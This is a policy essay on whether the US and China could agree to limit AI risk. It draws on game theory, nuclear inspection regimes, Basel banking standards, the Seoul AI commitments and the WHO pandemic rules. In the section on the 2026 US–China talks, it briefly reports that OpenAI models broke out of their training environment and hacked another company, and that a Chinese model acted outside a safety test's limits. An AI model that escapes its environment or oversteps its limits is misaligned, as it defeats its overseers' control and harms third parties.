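If B complies, A does best by complying too, because a world without a race is worth more to A than a risky lead. If B races, A does best by racing. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will comply. Complying then gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint pays only if

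4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3.

If A thinks B has a 60% chance of complying, A will race, although both would prefer joint restraint. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone (Fortune, 2026). The worse a race would be for A, the less confidence A needs in B to comply itself. If A scored a race between the two at 1 instead of 2, any probability above 50% would be enough.

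If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because A expects a lasting military advantage, racing gives A an average of 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any possible value of p. A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would comply, so trust alone cannot solve the problem. B reasons the same way, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and score 2, when they could have scored 4 if both had complied.

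Much of the dispute about an AI race is over which of these games the United States and China are playing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each of them. That holds in the first game if each government has enough confidence in the other, but in the second only if inspections and penalties change the scores. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explicitly chooses the trust dilemma, with scores of 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone, on the view that a race would be very dangerous even for the winner.

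*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that hurts both countries, so this result follows almost directly from how the formula defines security. The model may still describe how a government behaves if its leaders think the warnings are a hoax, as Trump says he does.

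Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that can produce either result. They assume that racing towards superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If it is bad enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is somewhat less bad, they may face a trust dilemma, and if governments fear it less than they fear a rival's lead, both race. There is also a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause at present, but that it is growing as more people come to fear a loss of control. (Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

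Even a fairly small chance of catastrophe may be enough to dissuade a government from racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two states that value winning the race about 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power. If breaking an agreement first gives a state at most a 75% chance of winning, the gamble is worth up to 1.125 times the existing balance (0.75 × 1.5). About an 11% chance of catastrophe would cancel that advantage, but both governments have to believe in the danger. If one sees a trust dilemma and the other sees a prisoner's dilemma, the second will race, and the first will race in response.

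### How much detection is enough

Inspection can make an agreement work even in the second game, because it turns a secret breach into a gamble. An undetected breach gains A 1, the difference between 5 and 4. Suppose that A loses 4 when inspectors catch it, and let q be the probability that they do. Complying is the better choice if

4q > 1 − q, which means q > 1/5.

Inspectors therefore need to catch only slightly more than one breach in five if A loses 4 points when caught. If B's only response to a detected breach is to start racing again, A's score falls just 2 points, from 4 to 2, and inspectors must catch more than one breach in three. To raise the loss to 4, the parties would have to add another penalty, such as the loss of trade.

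*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar figure from a more detailed model of a pause between a leading country and a follower. In its example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a secret advance when the penalty is a return to the race. But a country that cheated anyway would still go undetected 68% of the time. A government would need much better inspection to protect itself against a reckless rival as well as deter a calculating one.

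The inspectors also have to find the breach in time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it started two years in. In his example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months. He chose these inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the model suggests that a treaty could fail even if nobody cheats and the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. In both his model and the one by Roussel and colleagues, agreement is harder between near equals, and the United States and China are probably closer to equal than the US government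 would like.

Some American critics think a treaty would bind only the United States. NIPP (2026), a US think tank on defence policy, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. It expects Americans mostly to obey the rules because courts enforce them, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that its members do not. The point about American compliance has some force. Journalists, employees and courts would help to expose an American breach, so q is probably higher for the United States than for China even without inspectors. That difference is a reason to insist on inspections in China, and it counts against a treaty only if no acceptable inspection could make the chance of detection high enough.

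### What inspection gives away

States could solve the problem of cheating by allowing inspections, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to a military base may confirm that it holds no banned weapons, but may also show the visitors how to attack it. An arms control deal therefore needs to give inspectors enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that their side gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

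They find this conflict in three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required, because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without entering a shipyard. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

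The scores in the compliance game illustrate how this could affect an AI treaty. Suppose that full access to A's laboratories would catch 60% of breaches but reveal secrets worth 2.5 to A. A would score 1.5 under the treaty, less than the 2 it gets from an open race, so it would refuse to sign. If restricted access caught 25% of breaches and revealed secrets worth only 0.5, A would score 3.5, and a penalty of 4 would still be enough to deter breaches. If access were so restricted that it caught only 10%, B would have no reason to rely on the inspections, even though A would have little to fear from them. A treaty is possible only if some form of access catches more than 20% of breaches and reveals secrets worth less than 2 to A.

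Negotiators rarely know these quantities, so they have to bargain over them. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Under a global risk limit, states would face the same difficulty twice, because each would need to accept some chance that its rivals are cheating as well as some chance of catastrophe.

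### Nuclear inspections and the Additional Protocol

States have argued about this trade-off in nuclear inspections for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they have not diverted any of it to weapons. Inspectors applying these ordinary safeguards mostly visit places the state has declared. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it has seldom done so, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

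This system missed a large secret programme in Iraq to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered the programme after the Gulf War. Iraq had carried out some of the work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

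In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model text for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. A state that adopts it must report on its uranium mines, its nuclear fuel research, its production of centrifuge parts and its exports of specialised equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, under a right called "complementary access", to look for undeclared material or settle a question about the state's reports. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours or less can be enough for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared uranium.

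The text provides for "managed access" to address the fear of exposure. A state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. In practice it might cover a piece of equipment, turn off computer screens or choose the inspectors' route through a building. But the arrangements must still let the inspectors give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material. If a state blocks the usual way of checking, it has to help them find another.

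The United States wanted more protection than that. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it had no duty to accept inspections, and it volunteered partly to encourage others. Its protocol, in force since January 2009, excludes any case where inspectors would gain access to activities "with direct national security significance" or to related places and information, and Washington decides which cases those are. China's protocol has been in force since 2002 and mostly covers its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons. The two countries that lead in frontier AI have therefore both accepted the Additional Protocol in forms that keep inspectors away from their most sensitive work.

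### Brazil, Argentina and Iran

More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, so their governments evidently consider intrusive inspection compatible with sovereignty. Brazil and Argentina, however, had not signed one by 2025. Both ran secretive nuclear programmes under military governments and regarded each other as rivals. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries. Brazil and Argentina argue that these inspections already give the world enough assurance.

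Brazil has other reasons for resisting inspection. Its navy developed the centrifuges at the Resende enrichment plant and is working on a nuclear-powered submarine, and the government wants to protect both technologies. In 2004 it put up panels to hide the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors. After months of argument, the two sides agreed that inspectors could check the surrounding pipes and equipment while the centrifuges stayed hidden. Brazil also objects to the unequal treatment of states. In its 2008 defence strategy, it said it would accept no further restrictions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

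Argentina has fewer secrets of this kind, but it has been reluctant to accept the Additional Protocol without Brazil, since their arrangement depends on equal treatment. Both countries also lose less by refusing the protocol than they once did, because in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, accepted a regional system like theirs as an alternative to it for the most sensitive exports.

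Brazil's resistance to inspection is not good evidence that it is hiding a weapons programme, because a state may block inspectors for reasons that have nothing to do with cheating, as with Iraq after 1991. But a rival cannot easily tell such a state from one that is cheating, so a refusal still damages trust.

Iran used inspectors' access as a bargaining tool. It signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003, after enrichment work it had concealed for years was exposed, and applied the protocol without ratifying it. It stopped in February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported its case to the Security Council, and resumed in January 2016 under a nuclear deal that gave it sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol again in February 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, its parliament voted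 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA altogether.

Inspectors had access in Iran only as long as the wider political bargain held. The chance of detecting a breach fell as relations worsened, which was when other states most needed the information. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by making inspection a ratified duty and requiring a long notice period for withdrawal, though neither measure would stop a determined government from shutting inspectors out.

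### What carries over to AI

The nuclear practice of inspecting declared sites would probably carry over well to AI, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. States could declare their large data centres and chip stocks, and inspectors could compare those declarations with sales records and power use. Belfield acknowledges that this would work less well if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power.

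Managed access is also useful, but its details matter more. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley takes this comparison from the work behind Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) and places AI data centres between the two, since they are easy to see but may serve commercial customers and intelligence agencies at once. He wants monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying, and to let that state check what the monitors collected and kept. He doubts anyone has shown this can work against a hostile government. Even harmless-looking records may reveal a developer's schedule once a rival analyses them with better AI.

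Software is harder to account for than uranium. If a state diverts a kilogram of uranium, its stock is a kilogram short, but a thief can copy a trained model without removing the original. The copy can run in another country, or in a data centre too small to declare. Inspectors would do better to monitor the chips during training than to look for copies afterwards. Daley observes that if they discover a banned model only after someone has copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

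Commercial secrets would be a much bigger obstacle than they were at Resende, where inspectors could account for the uranium without seeing the centrifuges. To judge the risk from an AI model, inspectors may need its test results and details of how the developer trained it, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. They admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. They accept both drawbacks because they think a race could end in human extinction, so a government that considers extinction very unlikely has little reason to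 accept them.

The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, whereas Stauffacher's proposed rules would start at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, a hundred to a thousand times higher. Both figures measure computing power, not risk, so even if inspectors confirmed every number a state declared, that state and its rivals could still disagree about whether it was within the risk limit.

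Such disputes also weaken deterrence, because a state that complies may be penalized anyway. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state 10% of the time, and the state loses 4 from a false accusation, as it would from a true one. A compliant state then loses 0.4 on average, and the chance of detecting a real breach has to exceed 28%, up from 20%, to deter cheating. A treaty that inspectors could apply by counting chips would produce fewer false accusations than one that required them to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but it would be further from a true global risk limit.

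### The US–China talks of 2026

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing said in September 2026 that they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. This is a version of the second fear, in which China worries less about American cheating than about what Washington would do with an agreement.

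The two governments make similar accusations against each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. China replied that Washington wanted to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly. When Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, called for slower development and continued limits on chip sales to China, the Chinese foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". But Amodei had also written that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. That week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

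Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the rivalry a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself leave both less secure. This describes the American chip controls fairly well. Washington sees them as a way to keep a dangerous technology from a rival, while Beijing sees them as proof that the United States wants it to stay behind.

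US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the week Xi visited Washington. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. However, officials had evidently discussed AI safety before the two-year halt. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. On 24 September, before he met Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi then said beside him at the White House that people must always keep AI under control.

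The notification proposal avoids most of the fear of exposure, because a government would report an incident without letting anyone into its laboratories. Both countries have reason to want it. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked another company, Hugging Face. It also reports that Kimi-K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. But a notification system relies on each government to report its own failures. It sets no limit on risk, and B could not use it to check whether A complied with one.

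Going further would require each side to accept something it dislikes. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The threat might make refusal less attractive, but it would also confirm the suspicion that safety talks are a form of containment. The United States also has a security reason to offer some openness. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) warns that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they thought American AI threatened their survival, and suggests that Washington show it would not use AI that way.

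In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks the two countries could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other. They would still have to trust the methods used to detect those signs. Daley suggests that experts from both countries test the methods together before negotiators commit to a treaty, measuring what each one detects and what information it exposes. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban. For AI, he wants short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially, before the two presidents agree on a limit.

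## Safety standards that advise but do not bind

A government that would accept common AI standards as advice but not as law can cite nuclear power as a precedent. More than 140 states let inspectors search for undeclared uranium, but each decides how safe its own reactors must be. Because a reactor accident can contaminate several countries, this arrangement is a fair test of how well states manage a shared danger through advice.

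### Why safeguards bind and safety rules do not

The IAEA's Statute treats safety standards and safeguards much alike. Under Article III.A.6, the agency may set safety standards, and it must apply them to its own operations and to projects that use its materials, equipment or information. It can apply them elsewhere only if a state or the parties to an agreement ask. Article III.A.5 contains similar terms for safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but no treaty did the same for safety standards.

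Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, recalls that people in the 1950s expected the agency to inspect reactors for safety as well, an aim it abandoned in the 1970s. It has sought binding standards since the 1960s, but its board has never agreed to them. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, powerful states defeated a proposal that governments formally commit to hosting safety reviews.

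According to Hibbs, states object partly because they fear that a binding minimum would be hard to improve later and that an international regulator would blur the principle that each state is responsible for overseeing its own plants. The second objection is more serious, because if the international regulator approved a reactor that later melted down, the national regulator could blame it. There is probably also a less principled reason. The duty to accept safeguards falls on states without nuclear weapons, so the United States and Russia could support it with little burden on themselves, whereas binding safety rules would apply to their own power stations. A global limit on AI risk would also mainly constrain the most powerful states.

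Governments do accept binding safety rules in return for help. States receiving technical or reactor assistance from the IAEA must first sign an agreement to apply its standards, according to an article by the agency. When it assists a project, the agency can examine the reactor's design, require its own safety measures, send inspectors and withdraw its materials if the state fails to correct a breach. An AI body could attach similar conditions to computing capacity it provides to poorer countries, but it would have no such leverage over states A and B, which need no help.

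Everyone else adopts the standards by choice. Tonhauser (2009), in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*, counted more than 200 standards, and states may copy them into national law as they see fit. The rules for transporting radioactive material go beyond voluntary adoption because they are incorporated into international air and sea rules and European road and rail agreements. A ship carrying this material needs another country's permission to dock, so common rules make transport easier for everyone. Reactors don't move, so their owners need no such permission.

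Tonhauser, who headed the agency's treaty law section, thought that non-binding texts sometimes attract more support than treaties. Between 2003 and 2009, 94 states pledged to follow a code of conduct on radioactive sources, while only 10 joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The comparison overstates the code's advantage, because the convention had been open since 1994 and most countries with reactors had already joined. The figures also don't measure whether states kept their pledges.

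### A treaty that works by peer review

States negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The treaty is binding, but it mostly obliges governments to take "appropriate steps" towards safety and to report on them. Its preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), calls it an "incentive Convention" and reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant.

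The convention sets no tolerable level of risk, and national regulators have chosen different ones. According to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, operators in the United States must keep each reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, while the French figure is 1 in 100,000. Britain relies less on numbers and asks operators to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. If 400 reactors each just met the American figure, core damage would be expected about once every 25 years, compared with once every 250 years at the French figure.

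Each party reports on its safety programme roughly every three years, and the others send written questions before they all meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The debates are confidential to encourage frankness, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). The agency publishes the national reports afterwards unless the state concerned objects.

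Most parties take peer review seriously. Before the April 2026 meeting they asked one another 5,481 questions and left only 79 unanswered, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). Of the 98 parties, 13 submitted no report, but none of those runs a nuclear power plant. China, which runs dozens, submitted its report late. Groups of countries agree on each state's review by consensus, which presumably softens the criticism. Peer review also depends on a government controlling its plants. The UK government complained in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant prevents Ukraine from fully carrying out its duties.

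### The Swiss amendment

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to the convention. Countries would have to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years. They would also have to apply these objectives to existing plants to find and make "appropriate safety improvements". The proposal set no numerical limit and provided for no new inspectors. Two-thirds of the parties voting in 2014 agreed to hold a conference on it.

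The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify it, and that stricter terms might put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, called the resistance mainly political and said many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants. That fear was reasonable, since more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, and some industry estimates had French utilities spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones (Bloomberg, *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*).

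On 9 February 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It asks for much the same things, but its principles are to guide states "as appropriate", and operators of existing plants are to make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains the text and the parties' promise to review one another's progress. Russia's delegate said that only a decision reached by consensus could be expected to lead to consistent action (Berdennikov, *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov*, 2015). The parties still report against the declaration's principles, so it has had some lasting effect.

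Seven months earlier, the EU had made similar objectives binding on its own members. Its directive applies them to plants first licensed for construction after 14 August 2014. For older plants, it uses them as a reference for "reasonably practicable safety improvements", almost the same phrase as in Vienna. The main difference is enforcement. In 2018 the European Commission demanded that Belgium, Poland and Spain finish writing the directive into national law (*June infringements package*, 2018), and it can take a government that refuses to court.

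Even so, EU governments kept much of their control. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014) repeats an earlier statement that decisions on safety measures and the supervision of plants remain solely with operators and national authorities. The directive sets a common objective, and each state judges whether a particular reactor meets it. The wording of that objective also began as advice from WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, according to *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety*, a notice from Germany's environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium).

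### A common number for banks

Bank regulation has gone further towards a shared level of risk, again without a treaty. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. But its first standard, in 1988, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, and more than 100 countries eventually wrote versions of it into their own law.

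One of the committee's later formulas includes an explicit tolerable risk level. The committee's 2004 rules let large banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need against bad loans. The formula is meant to require enough capital that a year's losses should exceed it in only one year in 1,000. In 2013 the committee found that banks could judge the same loans differently enough to move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by two percentage points. It later limited how far a bank's own model could reduce its requirement. AI developers that estimate their own risk would have the same incentive to choose a favourable model, and much less data to correct that model.

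Adoption has been uneven. The committee judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" in 2014, but the EU faced no penalty. The United States, Britain and the EU all missed a January 2023 deadline for the last of the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The EU and Britain later postponed parts of those reforms while they waited to see what the United States would do.

The ICT4Peace proposal for a binding core of AI rules is modeled on the reforms that followed that crisis. Its legal force would be new, though, because Basel standards bind a bank only once the bank's own government enacts them. Copying Basel exactly would mean agreeing on a common numerical limit on AI risk and trusting each legislature to adopt it.

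### When advice changes conduct

Advisory standards work best when those who ignore them lose money or trust. A bank from a country with weak rules may pay more to borrow, and foreign regulators may refuse to let it open a branch. Hibbs describes a milder pressure in nuclear power. Governments that sell reactors urge new buyers to host IAEA reviews, and if a state refuses, its own public may suspect it is hiding something.

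A shared fear of accidents also helps. A meltdown in one country turns voters elsewhere against reactors, so operators have a selfish interest in one another's safety. Rafael Grossi, the president of the Vienna conference, told delegates that by 2015 nearly all the parties with nuclear plants had reassessed them in light of Fukushima or promised to.

But those reassessments came after the accident. Although Japan had an experienced regulator and belonged to the convention, its officials and operators overlooked weaknesses in the plant's design and their emergency planning because they believed the plant was safe enough. Peer review did not change that belief, and it is a poor defence against a mistake that a country makes sincerely and describes in its own report.

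Competition weakens advisory standards more in AI than in nuclear power. A Spanish utility loses little if a French one runs its reactors less carefully, so competition gives it little reason to ignore good advice. An AI developer that delays a system for extra tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and its government may fear losing a military lead. Banks face some of the same pressure, which helps explain why regulators waited for one another to implement the last Basel reforms.

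### What became of the Seoul commitments

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter on paper than the Vienna Declaration. Besides defining thresholds for intolerable risk, the 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

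Many signatories published safety frameworks, including the leading American developers, though some missed the deadline. The frameworks have made companies' plans easier to compare, but each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be a sensible response to competition, but it means one careless developer could lead others to loosen their standards.

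Behrens and Özcan contrast this with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, where government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and inspectors return regularly. The Seoul commitments lack even an equivalent of the convention's review meetings, where governments must answer other countries' written questions. States could easily add such meetings without agreeing on a risk level or letting anyone into a laboratory.

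Governments have done less to carry out their own pledge. The 27 nations and the EU that promised to define thresholds have not agreed on a common one, and China did not sign, although one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, joined the companies' commitments. Lawmakers have made parts of the voluntary system binding through the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, which both require frontier developers to address severe risks. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) finds that these laws, like the Seoul commitments, largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods, but experts disagree on what those are. A developer can therefore comply without showing that its risk is below any particular level.

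### Impossible, or only avoided?

The Swiss amendment failed because the parties chose not to vote on it, preferring a weaker text that covered everyone to what Grossi called a "two tiered" system. The convention allowed two-thirds of all parties to adopt an amendment without consensus, and the amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it, so the United States and Russia could have stayed out. Its failure therefore does not by itself show that states will not accept binding safety rules. The EU directive shows that a binding version was workable, at least among countries that already shared a court.

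That choice would be harder to make for AI. If a group of European countries upgrades its reactors, its neighbours are safer whatever the United States and Russia do. A binding AI limit that left out the United States or China would miss much of the risk, so C would gain little from a strict treaty among states with no frontier developers.

None of these precedents shows that the leading powers would bind themselves to a numerical risk level and let outsiders check it. The nuclear texts contain no such number, and the Basel figure depends on national law. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would go well beyond these precedents. It would empower a network of national AI safety institutes to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

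Nuclear governance suggests that resistance can weaken quickly after a disaster. Hibbs argues that the scale of Chernobyl left the Soviet Union without the political leverage to resist, which helped the IAEA extend its role and led to three new conventions. If governments wait for a similar shock before they accept binding AI rules, that shock may be the catastrophe that a limit is meant to prevent.

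## The sovereignty backlash against the WHO's pandemic rules

Covid-19 was a shock of this kind. It killed millions of people, and governments responded by negotiating new international rules for the next pandemic. But the pandemic also set off a campaign against those rules. Campaigners accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of seeking the power to lock down countries and impose vaccines. Neither of the two texts that governments adopted gives the WHO that power, and one explicitly rules it out. The United States rejected the new rules anyway. An AI treaty could therefore face a sovereignty backlash even if it gave no international body the power to command anyone.

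### What the two texts require

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks that could cross borders. The current version dates from 2005 and had 196 parties when governments amended it by consensus on 1 June 2024. Parties already had to report a possible international emergency to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that needs a coordinated international response and is spreading widely between countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after consulting a committee of experts and the state where the outbreak is happening, but that state cannot veto the decision.

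Under the amendments, each party must also name a national authority to coordinate its work, and must build up its ability to prevent outbreaks as well as respond to them. That includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation". Parties agree to help one another obtain vaccines and medicines, but only as far as their own laws and resources allow. Developing countries wanted a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing money and look for more. A new committee of all the parties will oversee the work but cannot punish anyone.

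The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is a separate treaty. Under the text in WHO (2025), parties promise to plan for pandemics, improve surveillance and encourage technology transfer, but most of these duties are heavily qualified. For example, a party must promote human, animal and environmental health in line with its own law, national circumstances and available resources, and only through measures "that it considers appropriate". This leaves a state about as much discretion as the phrase "it considers" does in trade law's security exception.

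Negotiators also agreed on a disclaimer, quoted by the Irish news site Gript, that nothing in the agreement gives the WHO Secretariat or the Director-General "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws. According to a WHO press release that Gript also quotes, this rules out orders to ban travellers, mandate vaccination or impose lockdowns. The Regulations have no equally explicit clause, but they recognise each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws and define the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice".

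### The claims about lockdowns and vaccines

On 18 July 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the country was rejecting the 2024 amendments. Its press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), claimed that the amendments "would give the WHO the ability to order global lockdowns".

They would not. Once the Director-General has declared an emergency, he can issue temporary recommendations, which governments are free to ignore and which expire after three months unless he extends them. The Regulations list examples of what he may recommend, such as quarantine for people who may be infected, screening at borders and refusing entry to travellers. The list does not include closing schools and businesses, but it is not exhaustive.

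The binding rules on health measures mostly limit the restrictions governments can impose. A government may protect its people more strictly than the WHO advises, but it may not restrict international traffic more than its chosen level of protection requires. If it turns away travellers or goods without a WHO recommendation, it must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. A country is therefore more likely to break the Regulations by closing its border than by refusing to lock down.

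The vaccination claim has slightly more basis. Senator Ron Johnson, quoted in the press release, warned that WHO emergency declarations could lead to vaccine mandates. The WHO may recommend that states require vaccination. But the Regulations forbid states to vaccinate travellers without their consent, except when a state acts under its own law against an imminent health risk. Any power to compel vaccination therefore belongs to national governments, and the amendments did not create it.

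Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were more careful in the joint statement that HHS published the same day. They did not mention lockdowns and complained instead of "undue influence" on American health policy. But they wrongly said that the amendments compel countries to adopt digital health documents, when the Regulations also allow paper ones. Some of their supporters seem to have confused the amendments with the Pandemic Agreement. Congressman Andy Biggs thanked Kennedy for standing firm against the Agreement, though Kennedy had just rejected the amendments. Another congressman, Tom Tiffany, objected to "unelected globalists", much as Trump did when he attacked the UN in his speech 14 months later.

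The South Centre (2025) blames "deliberate misinformation about WHO overreach" for some of the hostility. The lockdown claim was false by 2025, but it had some basis in earlier proposals. Governments had submitted more than 300 proposed changes to the Regulations, and a few would have deleted the word "non-binding" or had states undertake to follow the WHO's recommendations. Negotiators dropped those proposals. Opponents had been right to worry about them, but many kept objecting as if they had never been dropped.

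### How silence becomes consent

Amendments to the Regulations take effect by tacit acceptance, so a state that does nothing is bound without ratifying them. After the Director-General notifies the parties of an amendment, they have ten months to reject it or to enter a reservation, which excludes part of it. The amendment takes effect for everyone else two months after that deadline. A late rejection has no effect. A state that rejects in time stays under the older version of the Regulations and can withdraw its rejection at any time. A state that accepts an amendment but needs longer to change its laws can ask for up to another year.

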